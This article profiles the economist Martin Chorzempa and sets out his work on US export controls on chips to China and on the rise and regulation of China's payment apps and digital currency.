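# Martin Chorzempa on US Chip Export Controls and China's Technology Sector

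## Who Martin Chorzempa is and how US chip controls work

Martin Chorzempa is an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington. He studies Chinese financial technology and US restrictions on technology sales to China, especially semiconductors. His book *The Cashless Revolution* (2022) is a history of China's payment apps and the state's later move against the companies behind them.

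### Career

Chorzempa studied finance as an undergraduate, then did research at the Association of German Banks in Germany as a Fulbright scholar. He told Peter Renton (2022) in *Podcast 391*, an interview about the book, that China interested him more. A Luce scholarship took him to Peking University's China Center for Economic Research. He then moved to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank that brings officials, academics and financiers together, mostly in private. *Martin Chorzempa*, the author page from his publisher, Hachette Book Group, lists his years in China as 2013 to 2015, but Renton says he arrived in 2012. He learned Mandarin well enough to interpret between senior Americans and Chinese officials of vice-ministerial rank. He says he could not have written the book without reading the Chinese press and party documents in the original.

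He earned a master's degree in public administration from the Harvard Kennedy School in 2017 and joined the Peterson Institute that year as a research fellow. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called him as a witness in 2021. He was promoted to senior fellow in January of that year, according to the commission's biography of him, USCC's *Martin Chorzempa* (2021). Since 2026 he has held the title of Dennis Weatherstone Senior Fellow, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce conference profile. His profile at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists his fields as financial technology, digital currency, export controls and the screening of foreign investment. In late 2022 he told Renton that US-China technology was taking up more and more of his time.

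Both lines of work concern what a state can achieve by controlling technology firms. The Chinese government regulates companies on its own territory. With export controls, the US government tries to constrain Chinese companies that it does not govern, so it has to work through their suppliers, many of which are not American either. In both cases the firms have money at stake and look for ways around the rules, so the effect of a rule depends a good deal on how they respond.

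### Items, countries, uses and buyers

An export control is a rule that bans, or requires a licence for, the export of certain goods, software or knowledge to particular countries or firms, or for particular uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An American company may need a licence to send blueprints abroad. The controls also apply to sales between other countries, so a German company may need a US licence to resell a controlled American product to China.

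Chorzempa and Laura von Daniels explained the system for European readers in *New US Export Controls* (2023), a paper for SWP, a foreign-policy institute in Berlin. The controls consist largely of lists of goods, technology and services. Whether someone may export a listed item can depend on the country (such as North Korea), the use (such as a military one) or the buyer (such as Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones). *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, uses a similar classification with a separate category for services.

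Restricting exports of an item to a whole country is simple, but with dual-use goods it also stops a large volume of ordinary trade. Controls on particular buyers spare that trade but are easier to evade. Chorzempa and von Daniels point out that tens of thousands of Chinese firms hold licences to supply the military, while few of them appear on any US list.

A licence is the government's permission for a transaction that a control would otherwise block. Some sales of listed items don't need one. Officials weigh applications for other sales on their merits, but for the most sensitive sales they apply a "presumption of denial", which means they start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Chorzempa and von Daniels equate this with near-certain rejection and say that it has applied to Huawei in many cases. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export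 Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS clarified in 2023 that the presumption still leaves room for case-by-case approval. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the bureau reportedly approved licences worth more than $100 billion for exports to Huawei and to SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer. Suppliers may have shipped less than the licences allowed, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a total ban.

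The US restricts particular buyers mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign firms and bodies that suppliers may not send controlled items to without a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a firm has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests, which is a much lower standard than a court needs to convict. It can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

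### AI chips, the machines that make them, and nanometres

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those the American company Nvidia sells. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing explained that developers of leading AI systems need very large numbers of these chips. Limiting chip sales therefore also limits who can build such systems.

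Chip factories use specialised equipment to deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, project the circuit pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch the pattern into the surface, and inspect and test the result. American, Dutch and Japanese firms are the main suppliers of this equipment. Chorzempa and von Daniels put the US share of the world market at 42 per cent, and say that American firms supply almost all chip design software. Such products are chokepoints because few suppliers make them and buyers cannot readily replace them, which gives the suppliers' governments leverage. In *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021), Douglas Fuller writes that China was weakest in chipmaking equipment and design software.

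Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The number once roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip, but it is now only a label. A 7 nanometre chip has more densely packed transistors than a 10 nanometre chip and less densely packed ones than a 5 nanometre chip. Regulators use the same labels. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, the first Trump administration imposed controls on Huawei and SMIC to keep both companies from designing or making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres.

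### ZTE and the law of 2018

Export controls drew little attention in US policy until 2018, when the Commerce Department came close to destroying ZTE, another large Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Chad Bown, a colleague of Chorzempa's at the Peterson Institute, describes the case in *Export Controls* (2020), and the judgements in the paper are his own. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay a fine for breaking US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, a settlement observers considered fairly routine. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had violated the terms and issued a denial order, which cut the company off from American goods and technology. President Trump, then in a trade dispute with China, overruled his own officials and had them negotiate a new settlement.

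Bown worried that the president had turned a legal decision into a bargaining chip. Chorzempa and von Daniels focus more on the effect in China. ZTE depended so heavily on American technology that they call the order "a corporate death sentence", and they think it made China aware of how vulnerable it was. The two readings are compatible, since the episode showed both how much damage a control could do and that Washington might trade it away.

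In August 2018 Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, which is still the legal basis for most of BIS's work. The act permits the United States to impose controls alone, but it urges officials to consider dropping those that other countries do not adopt, since such controls are unlikely to work for long. Congress also told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed control, and left the administration to define the phrase. In October the government put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of stealing designs from the American firm Micron, on the Entity List. It argued partly that the case threatened the economic survival of US suppliers to the military, a broader idea of security than keeping weapons parts from adversaries.

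### How the Huawei ban leaked

On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the list, with a presumption of denial for licence applications involving any of them. BIS based the listing on a 13-count federal indictment in New York, which included a charge that Huawei had knowingly caused banking and other services to go from the United States to Iran without a licence. Chorzempa and von Daniels add that there was also concern about how embedded Huawei had become in the world's telecommunications networks. BIS listed another 46 affiliates that August.

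The listing applied only to items already subject to US export rules. The trade-law site International Trade Insights explained at the time that this included foreign-made goods only if they contained more than a set amount of controlled American content. The listing did not cover a chip with no American parts, made in Taiwan to a non-US design, even if the factory used many American machines.

Firms that manufactured outside the United States took over orders that American factories could no longer fill. Some of these firms were themselves American, and the ban gave them a reason to move production abroad, where they could still legally sell to Huawei. Chorzempa and von Daniels write that suddenly stopping all shipments would have cost US companies tens of billions of dollars, while their foreign competitors faced no such ban. They cite the example of satellites, on which the United States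 imposed stricter controls than other countries did in 1999. The US share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade. Other factors may have contributed to such a large fall, but the US government concluded that the controls had hurt the American space industry and protected nothing.

BIS also deliberately left a gap in the restrictions by issuing a temporary general licence, so that operators around the world could maintain the Huawei equipment in their networks and phone owners could get updates. The Rural Wireless Association told BIS that up to a quarter of US rural carriers were using Huawei equipment.

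### How the wider rule closed the leak

BIS used the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad. The rule applies US controls to foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology or equipment. The first version for Huawei, in May 2020, covered chips that Huawei or its affiliates had designed and that a foreign factory made with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. Commenters told BIS that this was unfair to companies whose comparable products fell under the controls.

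The second version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), took effect on 17 August 2020 and removed the design test. According to US Trade Monitor's *Expansion of U.S. Huawei Restrictions* (2020), it covered even generic, off-the-shelf products.

Suppose that a Taiwanese company designs an ordinary phone chip and has it made at a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, in Taiwan. Two conditions decide whether the seller needs a licence from Washington:

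- The foundry makes the chip with equipment that is itself the product of specified US technology or software. It does not matter where the equipment was built. BIS counts every stage of production, including inspection and testing, so one such machine at the end of the line is enough.
- The seller knows that the chip will go into a part or device that Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the sale in any other role, for instance as an intermediary.

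If both conditions hold, the chip needs a licence even if nothing in it is American, and BIS will normally refuse. American equipment is so common in chip factories from Seoul to Taipei that a supplier could hardly avoid meeting the first condition. The second also covers chips that a foundry sells to a module maker whose modules Huawei then buys. An industry association asked BIS to exempt older generations of chips, such as 28 and 65 nanometres, as less critical to security. BIS declined, but it would consider licences case by case for items that could support only 4G or older telecoms equipment. The same rule listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, bringing the total to 153, and ended the temporary general licence except for cybersecurity research.

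Huawei could still free part of its business from the restrictions by selling it, because the Entity List applies only to the parties on it. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium. BIS never listed Honor, and by summer 2021 Honor was selling phones with chips from the American company Qualcomm.

Chorzempa and von Daniels judged in 2023 that the August rule had seriously hurt Huawei, but that the company had survived and was building much of Germany's 5G network. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, is harsher and presents the campaign as a failed attempt to kill Huawei that also weakened the United States.

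Chorzempa and von Daniels worry that such a rule encourages foreign manufacturers to replace American technology, which they call "designing out". A manufacturer in Europe or Asia now knows that one American component or machine can bring its products under US law, so it has a reason to look for alternatives. Each time a firm switches, Washington loses some of the leverage it would need for the next control. Fuller had made a related point two years earlier, arguing that wider sanctions would make Chinese and foreign firms more willing to help China find substitutes. The danger grows slowly, and in 2020 it was mostly a forecast, because American chipmaking equipment was still too hard to replace for a foundry to give it up for one customer.

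## China's payment apps and the state's move against its technology giants

The Chinese government had direct authority over Alibaba and Tencent, the companies behind the country's two big payment apps, but let them grow under few rules for more than a decade. In *The Cashless Revolution*, Chorzempa argues that officials wanted private firms to shake up a backward, state-run financial system, then turned on the firms once they were powerful enough to resist the government.

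The Financial Times named *The Cashless Revolution* one of the best economics books of 2022, according to DigiChina. A Washington Post review quoted on Hachette Book Group's page for the book calls it "authoritative, comprehensive and thoughtful". The subtitle, *China's Reinvention of Money and the End of America's Domination of Finance and Technology*, has been harder to defend.

### From escrow to the super-app

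When Chorzempa arrived in Beijing, people paid for almost everything in cash and the state owned nearly all the banks. The government limited competition and held down the interest on savings so that banks could lend cheaply to the state's priorities, a system economists call financial repression. Chorzempa told Kuo (2022), in *Fintech and 'China's Reinvention of Money'*, that deposits often earned less than inflation.

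Buyers on Alibaba's online marketplace would not pay before they had the goods, and sellers would not ship before they had the money. Chorzempa told Griffith in the podcast interview *The Cashless Revolution with Martin Chorzempa* that many people therefore met in person, inspected the goods and paid cash. Alipay, which Alibaba launched in 2004, solved the problem with escrow. It held the buyer's money while the seller shipped and released it once the buyer confirmed delivery. Nobody knew whether this was legal. According to Asia Sentinel's *Book Review*, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, feared arrest when he ordered the launch from Davos in January 2004. By his own account, he told his staff that if anyone had to go to jail, he would.

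Tencent, a games and messaging company, created a virtual currency called Q Coin in 2002 to collect tiny sums for things like outfits for chat avatars. People were soon using it to buy things from one another. Officials tried to turn it back into something like a gift card, which cut the supply and pushed the price up. Tencent later added a payment service, WeChat Pay, to its messaging app WeChat.

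Both companies took payments in shops using the QR code, a square barcode that a Toyota subsidiary had invented for tracking parts. Any phone with a camera can read one, so a street vendor doesn't need a card terminal. The vendor can tape a printed code to a food cart, and the customer scans it and pays from the app into the vendor's account. American phone wallets relied on a short-range radio link instead, and Apple would not let other companies' apps use the one in the iPhone.

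Alipay next moved into savings. In 2013 the government capped interest on ordinary demand deposits at 0.35 per cent, but banks that were short of cash would pay about 6 per cent to borrow from other institutions. Alipay's money market fund, Yu'e Bao, collected small savings, lent them to the banks at the higher rate and passed on nearly all of the return. The timing was lucky, because the central bank was squeezing credit and the banks badly needed money. Users could put in as little as one yuan and withdraw it at any time. Chorzempa told Renton that the banks lobbied for a ban, but the government told them to compete. They had to raise their own rates, so even savers who never used the fund gained.

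From about 2014 the two companies combined payments, loans, insurance, taxis, shopping and chat in what Chorzempa calls super-apps. They used payment records to help decide whom to lend to, and investment records to help target advertising. Each app reached about a billion users. American start-ups at the time were instead each trying to do one of a bank's jobs better. Chorzempa thinks bundling worked in China partly because the existing services were so poor. Americans with decent banks and taxi apps had less reason to switch.

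### Why officials allowed it

In the early 2000s, Chinese regulators had to rescue largely bankrupt state banks and build a national debit-card network. Chorzempa (2021), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes their attitude to financial technology, or fintech, as "benign neglect". Foreign investors such as Goldman Sachs and SoftBank provided the early capital, without any state plan. Regulators issued the first rules and licences for payment firms in 2010 and 2011, after money-laundering scandals.

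From 2013 the Chinese government made its tolerance of private financial companies official policy. Zhou Xiaochuan, who ran the People's Bank of China (the central bank) from 2002 to 2018, believed the state banks would modernise only if they faced strong rivals. He and other reformers persuaded the party leadership to open banking, lending and investment to private companies, which operated under lighter rules than the banks. Officials also hoped these companies would lend to small businesses and rural households that the banks neglected.

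*China's Cashless Revolution*, a review in the conservative US magazine The American Spectator, concludes from this history that light regulation spurs innovation. China's experience with peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers, complicates that conclusion. At one point, these sites' new lending was equal to about a fifth of the banking system's. Many promised guaranteed returns and hid their losses. One, Ezubao, took about $7.6 billion from around a million investors before it collapsed. It had held its annual meeting in the Great Hall of the People, which investors read as a sign of official backing, and many joined protests when the money disappeared. The reviewer considers such failures acceptable for the sake of innovation, but many of the investors who lost money had believed they were taking no risk.

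### Credit scores and blacklists

Few Chinese people had ever borrowed from a bank, so lenders had no credit records to judge them by. Ant Group, the company that Alibaba set up to run Alipay and its other financial services, tried to solve this problem with Sesame Credit, which calculated a score from people's purchases and payments. Hotels and car-rental firms waived deposits for customers with good scores. Ant also offered high scorers easier visas and, for a time, a faster security line at Beijing airport. Officials objected that a finance company should not decide who was a security risk.

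They also worried about competition. If shopping with Alibaba raised a person's score, and the score led to a loan from Ant to spend with Alibaba, the system rewarded loyalty to Alibaba as much as creditworthiness. A rival without the data could not offer the same kind of scoring and credit.

Foreign reports often confuse Sesame Credit with the government's social credit system. Chorzempa told Griffith that the government system is "very low-tech", essentially a set of blacklists. He traces it to real problems, such as courts' inability to enforce their judgments, but says the punishments became harsher and spread to more people, including journalists whom the authorities barred from planes and trains. A hotel might turn away someone on a blacklist, but someone with a low Sesame score might only have to leave a deposit. Chorzempa looked for specific ways the two systems interacted and found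 it hard to identify any, though they may have exchanged data without disclosing it.

Tencent had more intimate data, since people used WeChat to talk to friends and family. Renton recalls its staff boasting that they could predict a divorce six months ahead with 95 per cent accuracy, though this was not a published result. Chorzempa thinks users would have been warier of a credit score based on this data than of one based on their shopping.

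The same records could be useful to the state. The central bank wanted Ant's data for its own credit bureau, and for years Ant replied that it was still cleaning the data. *Can Chinese Payment Apps Gain Traction Globally*, an extract from the book, adds that police officials described Alibaba resisting requests it thought unwarranted. Chorzempa concludes that the companies were never simply tools of the state. But their resistance seems to have depended on political connections, with little legal backing. During the pandemic, the authorities used health codes inside the apps, at first to let low-risk people out of lockdown. By late 2022, Chorzempa said, the codes were tracking people everywhere they went.

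### The halted share sale

In October 2020 Ant was preparing the largest share sale in history. It planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation of more than $300 billion, similar to JPMorgan Chase's. On 24 October, at a finance conference in Shanghai, Jack Ma said that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and accused regulators of suppressing innovation. Regulators were then working on rules that would have made Ant's lending much more expensive. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant halted its Hong Kong listing.

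The authorities then made Ant reorganise. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for preventing merchants on its sites from selling through rivals. New rules on data and competition affected consumer internet companies well outside finance.

Chorzempa has not always given the speech the same weight. In his 2021 testimony he said that stricter rules on privacy, monopoly and financial risk were already in preparation, "justifiably so", and that the speech contributed to the cancellation. In 2022 he emphasised politics more, telling Renton that Xi Jinping had made financial stability a priority and saw a businessman using his influence to weaken the rules and criticising the party's policy in public. The government then released regulations that it had held back because of the companies' political power. Speaking to Griffith, he combined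 the two accounts, saying that regulation was coming anyway but would have been slower and lighter without the speech. The speech let Ma's opponents present a technical dispute as defiance of the party.

The American Spectator treats the episode mainly as retribution against a critic and as proof that a semi-liberal economy could not last under Communist rule. Retribution explains the timing well, because Ant's loan book was hardly riskier on 3 November than on 23 October. It explains the content of the new rules less well, because governments elsewhere were also worried about technology platforms' market power and use of data, and China had just been through the peer-to-peer lending collapse. But neither financial risk nor monopoly explains why officials who had tolerated Ant's delays for years acted within days. Chorzempa's combined account fits the sequence best, although he admits that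 nobody can prove what would have happened without the speech. Well-connected people in China have given him conflicting explanations of why Ma made it.

### What changed afterwards

Beijing later eased the pressure. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, just under $1 billion, and said the big platforms had fixed most of their outstanding financial problems. In February 2025 Xi met a group of entrepreneurs that included Jack Ma and Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, a public sign that private technology companies were back in favour.

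The improvement did not extend to issuing money. *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Chorzempa, 2026) describes the case of stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. Hong Kong passed a licensing law for them in May 2025. Ant and the online retailer JD.com reportedly lobbied for tokens tied to the renminbi, China's currency, for use outside the mainland. Shares in likely beneficiaries jumped, officials became alarmed, and regulators in Beijing reportedly ordered both companies to pause their applications. Hong Kong's April 2026 licences went to HSBC and a joint venture that includes Standard Chartered. Chorzempa sees a general pattern of "cautious openness to experimentation but strong aversion to private digital currencies". He thinks Beijing might reconsider if the stablecoin market,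 which has stayed around $300 billion since October 2025, began growing strongly again.

### The e-CNY

The state has its own digital money, the e-CNY. The central bank began work on it in 2014, after a Bitcoin boom in China raised fears of losing control over money, and sped up in 2019 when Facebook announced a global currency called Libra. Public trials followed in four cities in 2020. People hold e-CNY in wallets provided by banks and other approved firms, not in accounts at the central bank.

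Chorzempa told the commission in 2021 that the United States should aim to get any digital currency "right" rather than be "first". He argued that most money was already digital and that the e-CNY had yet to prove cheaper or more convenient than what people used. CNAS's *China's Pursuit for Leadership in Digital Currency* (2021), testimony to the same hearing, described the e-CNY as part of a long-term Chinese strategy to build a fully digital economy.

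Chorzempa was less alarmed about privacy than many in Washington. The central bank would keep a record of every transaction, but the government could already obtain much of this information from payment companies. A wallet for small sums would require only a phone number, and the law would forbid the phone company from giving the owner's name to the central bank, though the police could request it in a criminal case. Merchants would learn less about their customers than Alipay and WeChat Pay did. Hoffman (2021) testified on the same panel about the project's surveillance aspects, in *China's Digital Currency Electronic Payment and Surveillance*. The protections Chorzempa described were largely promises from Chinese officials, and he has pointed out that China's courts are not independent.

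His doubts about demand have held up better than the fears of a rapid takeover. The American Spectator cites a former central bank research chief, who put the e-CNY's total circulation over two years of trials at only 100 billion yuan and called the results disappointing. By September 2024 a deputy governor was reporting 7 trillion yuan in transactions, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *China CBDC Tracker*, but that running total counts the same yuan each time someone spends it. Chorzempa agreed with Griffith that the e-CNY is the most overrated part of Chinese financial innovation. He said the world's banks are unlikely to give up the dollar if a Chinese customer won't give up Alipay to buy breakfast from a cart.

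In January 2026 the central bank changed the design of the digital yuan. Banks now pay interest on balances in wallets registered to a real name, and deposit insurance covers the money, Xinhua Silk Road reports. Chorzempa titled his blog post on the change "China Gives Up on State-Backed Digital Cash". The trade publication The Paypers, in *China introduces interest on digital CNY to boost adoption*, presents the interest as an attempt to win cross-border users. But 0.05 per cent a year is a weak incentive, and Chorzempa thinks the main aim was to stop the currency from drawing deposits out of the banks.

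The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says people often mistake the e-CNY for a rival to Alipay and WeChat Pay. In his 2021 testimony, however, Chorzempa named putting pressure on those two companies as a key motive for the project. The e-CNY looks much more like an ordinary bank account under its new design, so the Atlantic Council's view may be more accurate now than it was when the project began.

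### Has American domination ended?

The American Spectator admired the book but called its title "a bit hyperbolic", since Chorzempa makes no compelling case that American dominance is at risk. When Kuo asked him about it, he replied that Chinese companies had once copied Silicon Valley, but now Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were taking inspiration from Chinese apps. He also said that the United States still had "enormous advantages", so his claim was much more modest than the subtitle's.

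The book reports that the apps did badly abroad. Ant offered $1.2 billion for MoneyGram, an American money-transfer company, but gave up after a US national security review. WeChat attracted more than 20 million users in India in 2012, but its active users fell to between 6 and 8 million by October 2015. The app used too much data for Indian phone plans, and one feature exposed women to unwanted messages from strangers. News that India might ban it as a Chinese app did further damage. In the year to June 2020, only 0.5 per cent of Alipay's payments were international. The book extract concludes that Chinese firms pose a "minimal threat to U.S. payment companies and the U.S. dollar" until they build a dominant platform abroad.

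The currency figures in his 2026 testimony don't support the subtitle either. Between 2013 and 2025 the renminbi's share of foreign exchange trades rose from 2 to 8.5 per cent, but the dollar's also rose, from 87 to 89 per cent. (Every trade involves two currencies, so the shares total 200 per cent.) On SWIFT, the network that most banks use for payment messages, the renminbi's share rose to 4.7 per cent after Russia invaded Ukraine, then fell to about 3 per cent. Some of that traffic may have moved to China's own payment system. China has had more success with its own trade, settling 28 per cent of it in renminbi in the first half of 2025, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

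A newer possibility is mBridge, a platform that lets central banks settle payments directly in their digital currencies. By November 2025 it had handled about 387 billion yuan in total, around half of what China's main cross-border system moves in a day. Chorzempa called that "barely a rounding error" in the renminbi's international use, but warned that volumes might be growing quickly. OMFIF's *China is running the CBDC experiment the West designed away* (2026) puts the total at around $69 billion by July, up from $55 billion in November. About 95 per cent of it was in digital renminbi, so the other members were still using the platform almost entirely to trade with China.

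In 2021 Chorzempa warned that Washington's overuse of financial sanctions could push even allies to build payment systems beyond American reach, much as chip controls give manufacturers a reason to design products without American parts. He thought this was probably a much greater risk to the dollar than any digital renminbi.

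## The October 2022 chip controls and the problem of allies

The Huawei rules dealt with one company, but on 7 October 2022 Washington imposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking for the whole of China. Washington needed help from countries whose firms sold similar equipment or ran factories in China, and none had agreed to join. Chorzempa published two papers on the problem in 2023, one with von Daniels about Europe and one alone about South Korea.

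### What the rules restricted

Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or computers containing them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They also needed one for items going into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau used the foreign direct product rule to extend these limits to goods made abroad.

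The other measures concerned China's own production. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made chips at or beyond these thresholds:

- Logic chips, which carry out calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they used newer, three-dimensional transistors.
- DRAM, the working memory that loses its data when the power goes off, at a "half-pitch" (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less.
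- NAND flash, the storage memory that keeps its data, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

BIS would by default refuse licences for factories owned by Chinese companies, but would decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. American engineers also needed a licence to support production at these factories. The limits on equipment took effect at once, those on engineers five days later and those on AI chips after two weeks, so Chinese buyers had little time to stock up.

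Three weeks earlier, in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher of Carnegie China had argued against broad bans on older equipment, which they expected to hurt American firms without doing much damage to Chinese innovation. BIS left most older chipmaking unrestricted.

### Four trade-offs

In their March 2023 paper for SWP, Chorzempa and von Daniels described four choices a government faces when it writes an export control: how much to restrict, which countries to involve, how detailed to make the rules, and how much future leverage to give up for an immediate effect. They did not call the October 2022 controls a mistake.

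They accept controls where the United States is the only supplier, or where there is a strong moral reason not to sell, such as a product's use in human rights abuses. Otherwise a foreign competitor may make the sale, and the American firm loses revenue it needs for research. American firms hold 42 per cent of the chipmaking equipment market overall, but they are indispensable for some machines and replaceable for others, so a control can work well on one type of tool and fail on another.

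Controls can also cost companies sales of goods that no rule covers. Chorzempa and von Daniels cite a survey in which 45 per cent of American firms in China reported losing at least some sales because customers feared Washington would cut off their supplies. The firms answering had an interest in looser rules, but the customers' fear had a basis. The US government had put Xiaomi, a consumer electronics company, on a list of military companies, which suggested that almost any Chinese technology company could be listed. It reversed the decision only after a judge called it "arbitrary and capricious".

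A few like-minded countries can agree on controls quickly, but the controls achieve little if a country outside the group sells the same goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates international controls on arms and dual-use goods, has broad membership, but Russia is a member and its invasion of Ukraine froze the group's work. Against Russia, the United States and 37 other countries adopted similar controls within weeks, and Washington exempted its partners from the foreign direct product rule. The United States had no such coalition against China. It can use the rule to override reluctant allies, but only where it holds a chokepoint, and Chorzempa and von Daniels warn that resentful governments may then tolerate evasion by their own firms.

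The October rules were 139 pages long, largely because officials were trying to spare ordinary trade. A shorter rule would probably have restricted more of that trade. But companies that misunderstand a long rule may break it by accident, and others may give up legal sales to avoid that risk.

Weighing short-term against long-term effects partly means accounting for the leverage the United States loses when buyers design out American technology. Chorzempa and von Daniels add that the less American technology China buys, the less the United States will know about China's strengths and weaknesses. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He wants the government to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in domestic innovation. A delay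 might still be worthwhile if the technology matters most in the next few years.

### The satellite precedent

The satellite controls are Chorzempa and von Daniels's main historical example of a policy that backfired. In 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter munitions list, after investigations into whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets.

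The American market share could have fallen from 73 to 25 per cent because American sales shrank, foreign sales grew, or both. American sales would have dropped by about two-thirds if the size of the market had not changed, and foreign sales would have had to grow eightfold if American sales had not changed. The controls could have contributed to both changes. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space clearly designed out parts on the munitions list. A foreign satellite with even one such part needed State Department permission to be sold on, so the company marketed satellites without any and sold them to China.

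The controls probably caused part of the fall, but two percentages a decade apart can't show how much. Iridium, an American satellite-phone venture, went bankrupt in 1999, and investment in telecoms crashed soon afterwards. Operators also order so few large satellites that a handful of contracts can shift market shares noticeably.

The chip controls are only partly comparable to the satellite rules. The satellite rules applied to sales to nearly every country, so even a buyer in France had a reason to avoid American suppliers. The October 2022 rules were aimed at China, and American toolmakers could still sell freely to factories in Taiwan or Europe. European companies could also already build satellites, whereas CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* counts 11 types of equipment in the chip rules that had no foreign substitute. These differences make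 a fall on the same scale unlikely in the short run. However, the controls put a lot of revenue at risk, since China accounted for about a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2022, and Chinese toolmakers gain customers whenever an American supplier has to leave.

### Acting before the allies

BIS says it briefed and consulted close allies before issuing the rules. According to CSIS, Washington did not wait for them to agree because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because it wanted to show that it would bear any costs it asked allies to bear. The German Marshall Fund's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft* adds that acting alone can shake partners out of "trepidation and complacency". It notes that South Korea had reservations at first but later joined working groups on export controls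 and on a long-term exit from its factories in China.

The Dutch and Japanese response supports this argument up to a point. In January 2023, less than four months after the American rules, both governments reportedly agreed to adopt similar ones. Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. Since 2019, the Dutch government had blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling the most advanced lithography machines to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences to export some of ASML's older "immersion" machines, which can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. Neither government named China in its rules.

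The delay helped Chinese buyers. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, partly because ASML was filling older orders. If Washington had waited for a joint agreement, Chinese factories could have stocked up on American machines in the same way.

But American firms bear most of the cost until other countries follow. Exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore increased after the United States restricted its own, according to trade data. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November that the Dutch and Japanese had still not fully matched US controls on advanced Chinese factories. These factories could still get tools, parts and servicing from allied countries, and American firms were losing market share. McGuire recommends stricter controls by everyone. In July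 2026, Chen and Tozzi (2026) were still calling on Washington to rally its partners in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

Supporters of moving first disagree with Chorzempa and von Daniels's SWP paper less than they might seem to. The 11 types of equipment without a foreign substitute meet the paper's test for a justified control, and CSIS agrees that the policy could not last without the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries did follow, but more than three years later the gaps that Chorzempa and von Daniels had feared were still there.

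Chorzempa and von Daniels advised Europe to gain some influence over the rules. They recommended that the European Commission adopt controls strong enough for Washington to drop the foreign direct product rule for transatlantic trade, as it had done over Russia. They also suggested working with Japan and South Korea so that the United States could not decide alone what to control. However, many of these countries wrote their laws around the slower international system. Allen and Goldston conclude that American strategy depends on whether allies can impose controls outside that system.

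### The rules of October 2023 and December 2024

BIS had to revise its AI chip limits within a year. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS calculates processing power by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing power is 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia kept the same processing power, cut the data link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the new version in China as the A800.

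In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-link test, so the A800 needed a licence too. It also limited processing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries from which chips might reach China. The new equipment rules covered certain ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories that the Dutch did not yet control. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two such models.

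In December 2024, BIS restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including HBM made in South Korea. Large AI chips need HBM, which consists of stacks of DRAM that supply data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Neither earlier set of rules had restricted it for China as a whole, and CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says Chinese firms had acquired "massive volumes" of it. BIS also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List.

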